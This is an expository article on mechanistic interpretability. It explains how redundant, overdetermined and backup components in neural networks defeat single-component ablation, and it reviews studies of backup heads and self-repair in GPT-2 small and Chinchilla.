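# Overdetermined behaviour in neural networks: necessity, sufficiency and the attribution of causes

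## Features, interventions and three small worked examples

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Nobody specifies in advance what each step of a trained network's arithmetic is for, so researchers change something inside the network while it runs and observe what happens to the output. If the output changes, they treat the part they changed as partly responsible for it. This method runs into trouble when an effect is overdetermined, meaning that two or more causes are active at once and each would have produced the effect without the others.

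Suppose a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and that two features inside it, A and B, are each sufficient for that answer, with nothing else producing it. An analyst switches off A, restores it, and then switches off B. The model answers "Rome" both times, so the analyst wrongly concludes that neither feature matters. This problem may also arise in real models. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a group of six neurons that tolerates the loss of any one member. To explain the analyst's mistake, we first need to define what a feature is and what it means to switch one off.

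### What counts as a feature

When a network processes an input, each unit computes a number called its activation. A component is any internal part that a researcher can intervene on, such as a neuron, an attention head (a part of a language model that moves information from one word's position to another's) or an edge between two parts. A feature is a direction or learned unit in the activations that researchers take to represent something, such as the text being about a landmark in Rome.

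Many neurons carry several features, which is why Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, a theoretical paper on what makes an interpretation faithful, decline to treat the neuron as the natural unit. In one of their examples, two neurons jointly store two binary quantities, x₁ and x₂, in coordinates tilted by 20 degrees. The first neuron holds roughly 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂ and the second roughly −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂. Neither neuron represents a single quantity, so setting one neuron to zero damages the record of both. Rotating the coordinates back puts each quantity along its own direction, so that a researcher can change one without changing the other. Geiger and colleagues base their definition of a feature on this separability. Setting two different features must give the same result in either order, and setting the same feature a second time must overwrite the first setting.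 They leave open whether straight directions are always enough or whether some features need a more complicated change of coordinates.

How redundant a network appears depends partly on the choice of unit. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that ablating single units barely changed a model's next-word predictions, and attributes this to training having spread each feature over many units. It recommends removing the feature's direction instead, which removes the feature from all of those units at once. Many redundant neurons can therefore turn out to be one feature. Cases are harder when several features remain after the analyst has chosen the units sensibly. The worked examples assume that this choice has been made, and treat each feature as a variable that is on (1) or off (0).

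### A network as a causal model

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. Each variable has a range of possible values, and each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of others. Only the inputs come from outside. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small network in this form:

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

Here X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are hidden activations, and Y is the output. The network contains no randomness, so the input and the equations determine everything else. The equations are the program itself, rather than hypotheses about the world as they would be in medicine or economics, and a researcher can read and overwrite every variable. Mueller (2024) writes in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that causal methods suit networks so well partly because the computation graph is a complete causal graph.

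Setting a variable means replacing its equation with a constant, leaving all the other equations unchanged and computing the result. The usual notation is do(A = 0). *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives a numerical example. On the input (0, 1), a small network has a first hidden activation of −0.34 and an output of −1.2, which counts as "false" because it is below zero. Setting that activation to 1.34 raises the output to 0.48, which counts as "true".

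Intervening on a variable can also change the variables that depend on it. If B reads from A, setting A changes B's input and may change B's value. Keeping B fixed requires a second intervention.

### Ablation, noising and denoising

Ablation replaces a component's activation with a value meant to carry no information about the task, such as zero, the component's average over a dataset, or its value on another input. The choice can greatly affect the result. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, warns that setting activations to zero can cause disruptions that never arise in normal operation. In one study in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), zero ablation and resampling from other inputs gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

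Noising and denoising are more controlled. Both are forms of activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the technique with the landmark prompts. The clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in", with the answer "Rome", and the corrupted prompt is "The Louvre is in", with the answer "Paris".

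In noising, the researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while replacing the chosen component's activation with the saved one. If "Rome" disappears, the component was necessary to keep the behaviour. In denoising, the researcher saves the activations from the Colosseum prompt and inserts the chosen component's activation into the run on the Louvre prompt. If "Rome" appears, the component was sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two procedures are not symmetric and that neither result implies the other.

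Both procedures detect only what differs between the two prompts. Both prompts are in English and ask where a landmark is, so a feature that represents the language has the same value in both runs, and copying it from one run to the other changes nothing. If the Colosseum prompt were paired with its Italian translation instead, that feature would differ and the landmark would stay the same. A feature is therefore necessary or sufficient only relative to a pair of prompts, or a set of pairs.

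Three Boolean systems are enough to distinguish the cases that matter. In each, X is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, and Y is 1 when the model shows the behaviour, such as answering "Rome".

### The two-feature example: overdetermination

A and B both copy the input, and either can switch on the output:

A = X, B = X, Y = A OR B

| A | B | Y | When the row occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
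| 1 | 1 | 1 | clean input |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | only under intervention |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | only under intervention |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | corrupted input |

The two middle rows occur only under intervention, because A and B otherwise always agree. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false discoveries in the field, uses this system as its minimal case of two independently sufficient pathways.

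Philosophers illustrate this structure with a story that Mueller takes from Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a glass bottle. The rocks hit it at the same time and it shatters. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, and neither was a backup for the other. Similarly, A and B are both on when the network processes the clean prompt. Mueller finds the story contrived as an example from everyday life, where such coincidences are rare, but much less contrived as a model of a network, because all the neurons in a layer act on the next layer at once and some of them are likely to have similar effects.

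### The three-feature example: joint causes

A third feature, N, now has to be on as well:

N = X, A = X, B = X, Y = N AND (A OR B)

| N | A | B | Y | When the row occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | clean input |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | only under intervention |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | only under intervention |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | only under intervention |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | only under intervention |
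| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | only under intervention |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | only under intervention |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | corrupted input |

Joint causes produce an effect only when all of them are present. The simplest form is an AND gate. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit of this kind in a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds only to the two words together.

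Suppose that two heads copied "Nobel" instead of one. The circuit would then have the same structure as the three-feature example, with N representing "Peace" and A and B representing the two heads. Replacing both words with random ones would turn off all three features, as setting X = 0 does in the equations. A and B duplicate each other, but neither can produce the output without N. Any method for assigning causes should distinguish these two relations, and a plain OR gate can't test whether it does because it contains only duplicates.

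### The backup example: preemption

In the last system B watches A and comes on only if A fails:

A = X, B = X AND NOT A, Y = A OR B

| X | A | B | Y | When the row occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | clean input |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | only if someone sets A to 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | only if someone sets A to 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | corrupted input |

In this table, B responds to A. The equation for Y is the same as in the two-feature example, so a researcher who sets both A and B by hand can read the result from that example's table.

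In preemption, one cause produces the effect, and an idle backup would have produced it if the first had been absent. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw again, but this time Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's flies through the place where the bottle used to be. Let A stand for Suzy's rock striking the bottle and B for Billy's rock striking it. The equation for B includes NOT A because, once Suzy's rock has hit, there is no bottle left to strike. Billy's throw would have been enough to break the bottle, but Suzy's broke it.

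The literature does not consistently distinguish preemption from overdetermination. Some language models have backup heads, which take over when researchers ablate the heads that normally do a job. Mueller classes this as preemption. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites the same kind of compensation as a case of overdetermination, and Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates. The looser usage is harmless for some purposes, since in both structures something else can produce the behaviour if A is missing. But the structures differ on the clean input. Recorded activations alone would show both A and B on in the two-feature example, but only A on in the backup example.

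Inputs and outputs alone can't distinguish the three systems, because all of them compute Y = X. In each, the behaviour appears on the clean input and vanishes on the corrupted one. Every feature in these systems has the value 0 on the corrupted input, so noising a feature is the same as zero-ablating it, though in a real network the two interventions can have very different effects.

### Additive contributions

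Often the effects of several causes of an output add up, and the causes are neither duplicates nor partners. A language model gives every possible next word a score, its logit, and picks the next word according to these scores. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that in a transformer, the standard design for language models, the components add to a shared running total, so each can raise or lower the difference between two logits by its own amount. Suppose the score for "Rome" minus the score for "Paris" is −1 without A and B, and that A adds 3 and B adds 2.

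| A | B | "Rome" minus "Paris" | Higher-scoring answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 4 | Rome |
| on | off | 2 | Rome |
| off | on | 1 | Rome |
| off | off | −1 | Paris |

The two contributions are additive when the behaviour is measured by the score difference, so each changes that difference by its own amount whether or not the other is present. When the behaviour is measured by which answer scores higher, the same components form an OR gate. Whether a behaviour is overdetermined therefore depends partly on how the analyst defines it. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures for exploratory work because a yes-or-no measure can make a substantial contributor look unimportant.

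Mueller thinks that multiple causes in neural networks are generally additive in this sense, which would make the Boolean examples look like a worst case. But he gives two reasons not to rely on additivity. First, neurons can saturate. If two neurons each push a third close to its ceiling, the second adds almost nothing when both are active, so the pair behaves much like the two-feature example even on a continuous scale. Second, researchers usually keep only the components whose effect exceeds some threshold, which turns a graded measurement back into a list of causes and non-causes.

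## Why removing one feature at a time finds no cause

The analyst switched off A, restored it and then switched off B, each time testing whether the model would still answer "Rome" without that feature. This is the but-for test. A feature is a but-for cause of a behaviour if the behaviour would not have occurred without it, with everything else left free to respond to its absence.

### Hume, Lewis and dependence

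In 1748 David Hume defined a cause in two ways in the same passage. He first said that objects like the cause precede objects like the effect. He then added, as if rephrasing, that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". This is a different idea, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), it is hard to understand how Hume could have confused the two. Hume never developed the second idea, but David Lewis based a theory on it in *Causation* (1973).

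Lewis started from causal dependence between events. An event e causally depends on an event c when e would have occurred if c had, and would not have occurred if c had not. If both events happened, the first condition is automatically true and only the second needs checking. To check it, Lewis considers the possible situations that lack c and otherwise differ least from what happened. In practice this usually means keeping the past as it was, removing c by a small local violation of the laws of nature, and letting events follow those laws from there. Ablation uses the same method, except that it overrides an equation instead of violating a law of nature.

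In his 1973 paper, Lewis held that dependence is enough for causation but rejected the claim that causation requires dependence. Preemption shows why. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, two assassins take aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him, and her partner, seeing her pull the trigger, holds back. If she had not taken aim, her partner would have fired, so the death does not depend on her aiming. Lewis therefore defined causation by chains in which each event depends on the one before. The death depends on the bullet in mid-air, because by then the partner has stood down, and the bullet depends on the first assassin's aiming. No such chain leads from the partner to the death.

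Lewis offered no comparable solution for true overdetermination, where both assassins fire and both bullets kill. He thought such cases were unsuitable for testing a theory because people have no clear judgements about them. So his theory, the best-known one behind the but-for test, was never meant to settle the two-feature example.

### The test on the three examples

The table starts from the clean input, X = 1, and removes one feature at a time.

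| System | Removed | State of the other features | Y | But-for cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-feature | A | B = 1 | 1 | no |
| Two-feature | B | A = 1 | 1 | no |
| Three-feature | N | A = 1, B = 1 | 0 | yes |
| Three-feature | A | N = 1, B = 1 | 1 | no |
| Three-feature | B | N = 1, A = 1 | 1 | no |
| Backup | A | B switches from 0 to 1 | 1 | no |
| Backup | B | A = 1 | 1 | no |

In the three-feature example, N is the only but-for cause, but N alone gives 1 AND (0 OR 0), which is 0. Even all the but-for causes together can therefore be insufficient to produce the effect. Finding N is arguably more misleading than finding no cause, because the analyst may report that N produces the behaviour.

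The input X passes the test in all three systems, since every path to the output starts there. Removing one thing at a time finds the points that every path runs through, such as X and N, but misses those on parallel paths.

In the backup example, A fails the but-for test because B takes over when A is removed, and B fails because it was already off. If the analyst holds B at 0 and then removes A, the output turns off. This is no longer the but-for test, because it prevents B from responding to A's removal, but several later definitions of causation modify the test in a similar way.

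Lewis's chains of dependence would also make A a cause if the wiring had one more step. Let M copy A, and let the output be M OR B. Removing M leaves A on, so B stays off and the output disappears. The output depends on M and M depends on A, so A counts as a cause. But this fails if B responds to M instead of A, because removing M then turns B on and the output no longer depends on M. The extra step doesn't help in the two-feature example either, because B is on whether or not M is removed.

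Defining causation by chains of dependence also produces implausible causes. In an example Mueller takes from Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who notices it, ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking and the ducking depends on the boulder, so by Lewis's definition the boulder caused the hiker to survive. Mueller expects that dependence in neural networks generally isn't transitive either, unless all the information passes through one intermediate point. Showing that A affects M and that M affects the output is therefore not enough to conclude that A affects the output.

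### Mueller's argument

Mueller used these puzzles to criticise interpretability research. His first premise is that the field's causal methods test for counterfactual dependence, usually on one component at a time. Circuits are the subgraphs that carry out a task, and methods for discovering them combine many activation-patching measurements. These methods often require that ablating each part of the circuit changes the output. Researchers can patch several components together, but trying every combination isn't feasible.

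The second premise is that redundancy is common in neural networks. Mueller cites studies that found it in pretrained models, even for something as abstract as grammatical agreement. He also notes that engineers can prune a network, or train a smaller one to imitate it, without losing much performance. The pruning evidence seems weaker than the argument needs. A network might still perform well after pruning because it contains duplicates of active components, which are causes that ablation would miss, or merely because many of its components do very little.

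Mueller concludes from these premises that current methods probably find a smaller share of the causes than researchers expect, and that they miss causes systematically. More prompts and more careful measurement would not help with the two-feature example, because removing A has exactly zero effect every time. The analyst misses both members of a redundant pair, and nothing in the results indicates that the pair was there.

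His case of saturating neurons, in which A₁ and A₂ each push a third neuron close to its maximum activation, extends the argument to graded activations. To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose the third neuron applies a logistic function, which squeezes any input into the range from 0 to 1. Its input is −4, plus 8 for each of A₁ and A₂ that is active.

| Active neurons | Input to the third neuron | Its activation |
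|---|---|---|
| neither | −4 | 0.018 |
| one | 4 | 0.982 |
| both | 12 | 0.99999 |

Removing either neuron alone lowers the activation by less than 2 per cent, but removing both nearly eliminates it. An analyst who tests one neuron at a time and ignores effects below 5 per cent would discard both.

The two neurons need not have the same function. Mueller imagines one that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both feeding a component that predicts the names of countries. The two may be interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, but they would not be on more varied text, so he recommends diverse data as a partial remedy.

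Mueller argues against accepting a few missed causes just because the number of possible combinations is so large. Some kinds of phenomena may be more prone to redundant encoding than others, he says, in which case the missed causes are not a random sample and the resulting picture of the network is skewed. He names no such phenomenon, so this is a reason for caution more than a demonstrated bias. Missing some causes also matters less to someone who only wants one component that changes the behaviour than to someone who wants the whole mechanism.

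The other objection is that these puzzles assume causes either work or don't, whereas networks are continuous. Mueller grants that partial causes are easier to handle on a continuous scale, and notes that Lewis later adopted a graded notion of influence. But he argues that when several variables push a neuron to similar values, they are still hard to find by testing one at a time, especially once researchers apply a cut-off. The invented numbers only partly support this. Removing A₁ has a small but nonzero effect, so an analyst with precise measurements and no cut-off would detect it, but would still badly underestimate how much effect A₁ can have.

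He also concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, which limits the whole argument. Researchers had found examples of preemption and evidence of redundancy in general, and had demonstrated that overdetermination was possible. It remained unclear whether any group of components has the same effect when only some of its members are active as when all of them are. Where effects are additive, as he expects them to be in general, single ablations can detect each component. The second premise therefore has to mean that components duplicate one another so closely that removing one has no effect, which is a stronger claim than that networks contain spare capacity.

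A later theoretical paper, *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026), constructs a model in which several carriers hold the relevant information. It also constructs matched pairs of inputs for which patching shows each carrier to be sufficient, while ablating the carriers one at a time shows none of them to be necessary. This shows that the two kinds of test can disagree completely, but not how often they do in trained language models.

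Despite these problems, Mueller would rather keep the counterfactual theory and widen the experiments, by activating components that are off as well as ablating those that are on, and by searching over combinations. Theories based on regularity would count mere correlations as causes. Theories on which a cause passes a conserved quantity to its effect need a quantity to track, and it is unclear what that would be in a transformer. Counterfactuals are also easy to obtain in a network, unlike in a clinical trial.

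### Does ablation find the active cause in preemption?

Mueller treats preemption as the easier case. He writes that simple ablation would reveal the active cause, A, and that only the idle backup, B, would stay hidden until A was ablated. But he has just used Suzy and Billy to explain that preventing the active cause would not prevent the effect. These claims conflict whenever the backup compensates fully. In the backup example, the output is 1 with or without A, so simple ablation reveals neither feature.

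Mueller's claim holds when the backup compensates only in part. Suppose A adds 3 to the score difference between "Rome" and "Paris", and B restores a fraction r of this once A is gone. Ablating A then lowers the score difference by 3(1 − r). With r = 0.7 the drop is 0.9, which is noticeable but understates A's contribution by 70 per cent. With r = 1 there is no drop. Compensation in real models is often partial, so Mueller may well be right about the backup heads he has in mind. But the size of the drop depends on B as well as A, and *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* warns that measured importance reflects a network's self-repair as much as the component's role.

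Mueller suggests searching for backups by ablating the known components and checking whether new ones begin to matter. This procedure needs a component to start from. Under full compensation, single ablations don't reveal one, and they give the same results for preemption as for overdetermination.

### What evidence of necessity can show

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) draw a stricter conclusion in *Position*. They want interpretability researchers to match their claims to a hierarchy of causal questions proposed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest level covers association, such as whether a feature correlates with a behaviour. The next covers intervention, such as whether changing the feature changes the behaviour. The highest covers counterfactuals about a particular case, such as whether changing the feature would have changed the output for a given input. Evidence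 for one level does not by itself support claims at the next. The team compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They attribute this to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

They apply the hierarchy to a researcher who patches a set of components S, sees the behaviour change and calls S the mechanism. In their view the experiment supports only a claim of sufficiency, namely that the intervention is enough to shift the model's outputs on average over the prompts tested. Other pathways might have done the same. The claim that S was necessary concerns a single input x₀:

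output on x₀ with S set to 0 ≠ actual output on x₀

Joshi and colleagues classify this as a counterfactual, which they say requires a structural model specifying what stays fixed when S changes. Their example is a neural network that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and they ask what it would have answered if its fifth-layer activations had been those from the Colosseum prompt. In Pearl's three-step procedure, the researcher infers the background factors that explain the actual run, changes the activations, and computes the result with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary patching performs the second step but lacks the structural model needed for the other two. They still recommend testing with both noising and denoising as a practical step towards closing the gap.

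Yetman (2025) takes a more relaxed view in a philosophy paper, *Representation in large language models*, which defends using interventions to find out whether a model's internal states represent anything. The paper predates that of Joshi and colleagues but contains what amounts to a reply. Yetman accepts that a null result does not show that a state played no causal role. If a grease fire and a lightning strike are each enough to burn down a house, preventing only one of them does not save it. With a time machine, though, we could go back, prevent one and watch what happens, then do the same for the other. For a language model, "we do effectively have a time machine", since we can rerun it on the same input.

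Yetman treats overdetermination as a practical nuisance and discovering it as part of the explanation. Yetman gives the example of a beaver that builds a dam both because it responds instinctively to the sound of running water and because it imitates other beavers. Someone who learns that both causes are at work understands the beaver better. Yetman adds that every science that relies on interventions, including neuroscience, faces overlapping causes, so the problem gives no special reason to distrust interpretability.

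For the networks described so far, Yetman seems to be right about the principle. A network without randomness has no hidden background factors to infer, so rerunning it on x₀ with S set to 0 gives the quantity that Joshi and colleagues ask for. (If the model picks its words at random, the researcher can compare the scores instead.) Joshi and colleagues describe when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers as an open question.

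There is still good reason to require a structural model, because a rerun tests only the intervention that the researcher specified. In the backup example, removing A leaves the output at 1 if B can respond, but changes it to 0 if B is frozen. Both results are correct, and more reruns can't establish which condition the claim "A was necessary" assumes. Learned features are also harder to model, because the program gives exact equations for activations, but researchers have to work out for themselves how features depend on one another.

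Yetman's experiment also needs at least one more run to show that the fire was overdetermined. Yetman infers this from the house burning down both times, but the same would happen if the grease fire had gone out by itself, the lightning had struck the garden and a gas leak had done the damage. To exclude this, we must prevent the grease fire and the lightning together and see whether the house survives. Likewise, a feature that does nothing gives the same null result as A does in the two-feature example, and only removing A and B together distinguishes redundancy from irrelevance. The difficulty is practical, as Yetman holds, but it grows quickly, from four on-off combinations for two features to 1,048,576 for twenty.

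*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* reports that ablating single units had an effect of less than 0.001 nats (a unit of information). With an effect this small, the units could be either irrelevant or redundant. The additional evidence for redundancy is that ablating a whole block of units did more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

Removing one feature at a time can still rule out wrong explanations, even when it finds no cause. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the two-feature system to compare three explanations of the same behaviour. In the first, A is the whole circuit; in the second, B is; and in the third, the circuit includes both. All three correctly predict the output from the input. But if A were the whole circuit, switching it off on the clean input would switch off the output, and it doesn't. The same reasoning rules out B as the whole circuit,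 which leaves only the explanation that includes both features. In larger networks, where two pathways may be redundant in some contexts and not in others, the paper regards finding a set of interventions that rules out the wrong explanations as an open problem.

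## How much redundancy language models contain

Only experiments can show whether real models contain anything like A and B. The best-studied case is in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how it completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and researchers usually measure success as the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John".

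### The indirect-object circuit and its backup heads

In the circuit that Kevin Wang's team described, early attention heads carry information about the repeated name, "John", to the end of the sentence. There, three heads called name movers attend to the other name and copy it to the output. When the team ablated all three, other heads made up for much of the lost performance. The team labelled eight of these heads backup name movers.

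Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Conditional Co-Ablation* and measured how much each group of heads adds directly to the score difference, before and after setting the name movers' output to zero. The fourth row of the table is the total minus the heads' contributions.

| Part of the model | Intact | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
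| other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| everything else | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| total score difference | 2.57 | 2.29 |

If the other parts of the model had kept their original contributions, removing the name movers would have left a score difference of about 0.05. The actual difference was 2.29, so the rest of the model restored nearly nine-tenths of what the name movers had contributed. The eight backups supplied only about half of this (1.11). The other 133 heads shifted by 1.16, from favouring "John" on balance to favouring "Mary". Kevin Wang's team had already seen that the negative name movers, heads in GPT-2 small that lower the score of the right name, had a weaker effect after the ablation.

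Gong and colleagues then removed the name movers while holding the backups at their original outputs. This switched the output off in the backup example, but in GPT-2 small it lowered the score difference by a further 0.57, to about 1.72. The model therefore depends only partly on the backups' response.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, and named it after the mythical monster that grew new heads. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and ablated one layer at a time by substituting its output on other prompts. They then compared two quantities for the word that the model favoured:

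- The direct effect of a layer is the change in the word's score when the layer's output changes and every other component keeps its original output.
- The total effect is the change when later components are free to respond.

Ablation measures a layer's total effect, but researchers can measure its direct effect without ablation. Because layers add to a shared running total, researchers can use the model's own final step to convert one layer's output into scores, provided they hold the model's rescaling of the total fixed.

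For most prompts and layers, McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer also deprives later layers of their input. But when they ablated attention layer 18, for instance, attention layer 20 added more to the score than before. The late MLP layers (the blocks of neurons that alternate with attention layers), which normally lower the score of the favoured word, lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score, which corresponds to r = 0.7 in the earlier example of partial compensation.

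Only the first response is redundancy in the sense of one part replacing another. Suppose that an attention layer adds 10 to a word's score and that the MLP layers always cancel 70 per cent of whatever it adds. Removing the attention layer removes both the 10 and the −7, so its direct effect is 10 and its total effect is 3. The model appears to have restored 70 per cent, although nothing else in it could have produced the answer. Ablation still correctly measures the net difference the attention layer makes, which is 3. By layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response in Chinchilla 7B came from the MLP layers, so the 70 per cent figure is better read as an upper limit on how far one layer replaces another than as an estimate of it.

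Self-repair does not require dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Kevin Wang's team had suggested that backup heads result from dropout, but Chinchilla 7B shows self-repair despite being trained without it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break components by itself, which would favour networks that can tolerate the damage.

Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda followed in 2024 with a broader study of self-repair, which Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, call the most systematic to date. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and probably has no single explanation. They attributed part of it to a sparse set of neurons that oppose an earlier head, and do so less when that head is removed. Another part comes from normalisation. The model rescales its running total to a standard size before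 computing the scores, so removing a large contribution makes the remaining ones count for more, even though no component has taken over its role. Rescaling seems to be a minor factor in GPT-2 small, because when Gong and colleagues held it fixed, the backups' importance still grew about four-fifths as much.

### How to read a joint ablation

Compensation shows that some part of the model responds to an ablation. To test whether two parts can replace each other, researchers compare the damage from removing both with the sum of the damage from removing each alone. The earlier examples show the possible results.

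| Parts removed | Damage from each alone | Sum | Joint damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, two-feature example | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B, additive example | 3 and 2 | 5 | 5 |
| N and the pair A-B, three-feature example | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 |
| N and A, three-feature example | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |

If removing two parts together does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone, this suggests that the parts are substitutes, as in an OR gate, because each can compensate when only the other is removed. Damage equal to the sum suggests that the parts contribute separately and additively. Damage below the sum suggests that the behaviour needs both parts, as in an AND gate, or that they are successive links in a chain. In either case, removing one part already stops the behaviour, so removing the second adds little damage.

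In the last row of the table, the effects of N and A look additive, but A has an effect of 0 only because B duplicates it. A joint ablation can reveal redundancy within the set the researcher removes, but not between that set and the rest of the network.

The scale of measurement also matters. If a measure can't fall below zero, removing two components with large additive contributions may appear to do less damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone.

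Two parts of a model may both be indispensable even when ablating them together does less damage than the sum of the damage from ablating each alone. In that case the second ablation is redundant because it adds so little damage, but calling the parts redundant would wrongly imply that one can substitute for the other.

For the indirect-object task, Gong and colleagues report these drops in the score difference, from an intact value of 2.57:

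| Heads removed | Sum of separate drops | Joint drop |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| all 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads does nearly twice as much damage as the sum of their separate effects predicts, whereas the effects of removing a random set of the same size were roughly additive. The name movers and the backups therefore substitute for each other to a considerable extent. Removing the backups does 0.30 of damage while the name movers are present, but 1.02 once they are gone. The effects of the three name movers tested by themselves look almost perfectly additive, like those of N and A, so an analyst who tested only those three would have missed the redundancy.

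Even so, the eleven heads are only part of the mechanism. After they are removed, about half of the score difference remains, and the model still gives the right name the higher score on 71 per cent of prompts.

### Finding backups by removing the primary heads first

Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements of single components in the intact model cannot always find a backup. Their proof uses a small model:

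score = base + [q + (1 − q)b] × w

Here q is 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are absent, b is the backup's activation, and w is the contribution needed for the answer. A third component, n, is active but does not appear in the equation. When q = 1, the bracket equals 1 regardless of b. The components b and n then have the same activation, and both have zero ablation effect and zero gradient, so no score based on these quantities can distinguish them. When q = 0, removing b removes w, but removing n still changes nothing.

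Gong and colleagues call b a dormant backup, but b is 1 throughout, and for values of 0 and 1 the bracket equals q OR b. Their proof is therefore more about the two-feature example, in which both causes are on, than about preemption. The impossibility it establishes applies to both structures.

Conditional co-ablation measures each candidate head's ablation effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the primary heads, and ranks the candidates by how much the effect grows. This growth combines every interaction between the candidate and the removed heads, including interactions among three or more heads, so the subsets don't have to be tested separately. For 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, the method needs 283 evaluations.

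Four of the eight known backups ranked among the top eight candidates. Over the whole ranking, a known backup placed above another head with probability 0.94, compared with 0.60 for ordinary single ablation and 0.5 for guessing. To check whether any comparable disturbance would do the same, the team removed other sets of three heads that caused similar damage, and the figure fell to about 0.40.

Kevin Wang's team had identified the backups by removing the name movers, so these tests might seem circular. Gong and colleagues therefore defined a second set of likely backups using only the intact model, and their method did even better on that set (0.98).

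The evidence for hidden backups outside this circuit is weaker. Across twelve further tests in GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between a head's score and the repair it carried out averaged only 0.12. In eight other models, the team looked for heads that support induction, the copying of a word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Removing the heads the method selected, together with the main induction heads, did more damage in every model than removing random heads. But in three of the eight, removing heads chosen by ordinary single ablation instead did even more damage. The method also needs known components to start from, as does the search for backups that Mueller suggested.

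### Backups or standing opposition?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that ablation creates the impression that backup components lie idle until something fails, because deleting a component allows a comparison of only two states and nothing in between. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two core neurons that carry slightly more than half of the effect on the model's verdict about whether a statement is true. They varied the core's signal by a dose λ instead of deleting it. At λ = 1 the core has its normal activation, at λ = −1 it has its activation on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and λ = 0 is halfway between.

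At each dose they measured how much a later unit r contributed to the right verdict. The results lay close to a straight line:

contribution of r = own_r + γ_r × λ

Ahmad and colleagues call a unit a counterweight if its slope γ_r is negative, meaning that it contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and a relay if the slope is positive. Of 81 units that the core could influence, 68 followed the law, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses with a median error of 9 per cent of each unit's range.

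A straight line suggests a fixed coupling that was already at work in the intact model, since a unit that only came on when the core failed would produce a flat line followed by a rise. Many of the counterweights oppose the right verdict under normal conditions, and weakening the core reduces their opposition. One neuron in Gemma 2 went from −2.1 to +3.9 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the core's signal. The positive figure need not mean that the neuron carries its own information about the answer, because once the core favours the wrong verdict, anything that opposes the core favours the right one.

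Gong and colleagues' measurements fit the straight-line account surprisingly well. When they turned down the name movers in four equal steps, the average effect of removing one backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. But these are averages over eight heads, and heads that switched on at different points could also average to a nearly straight line.

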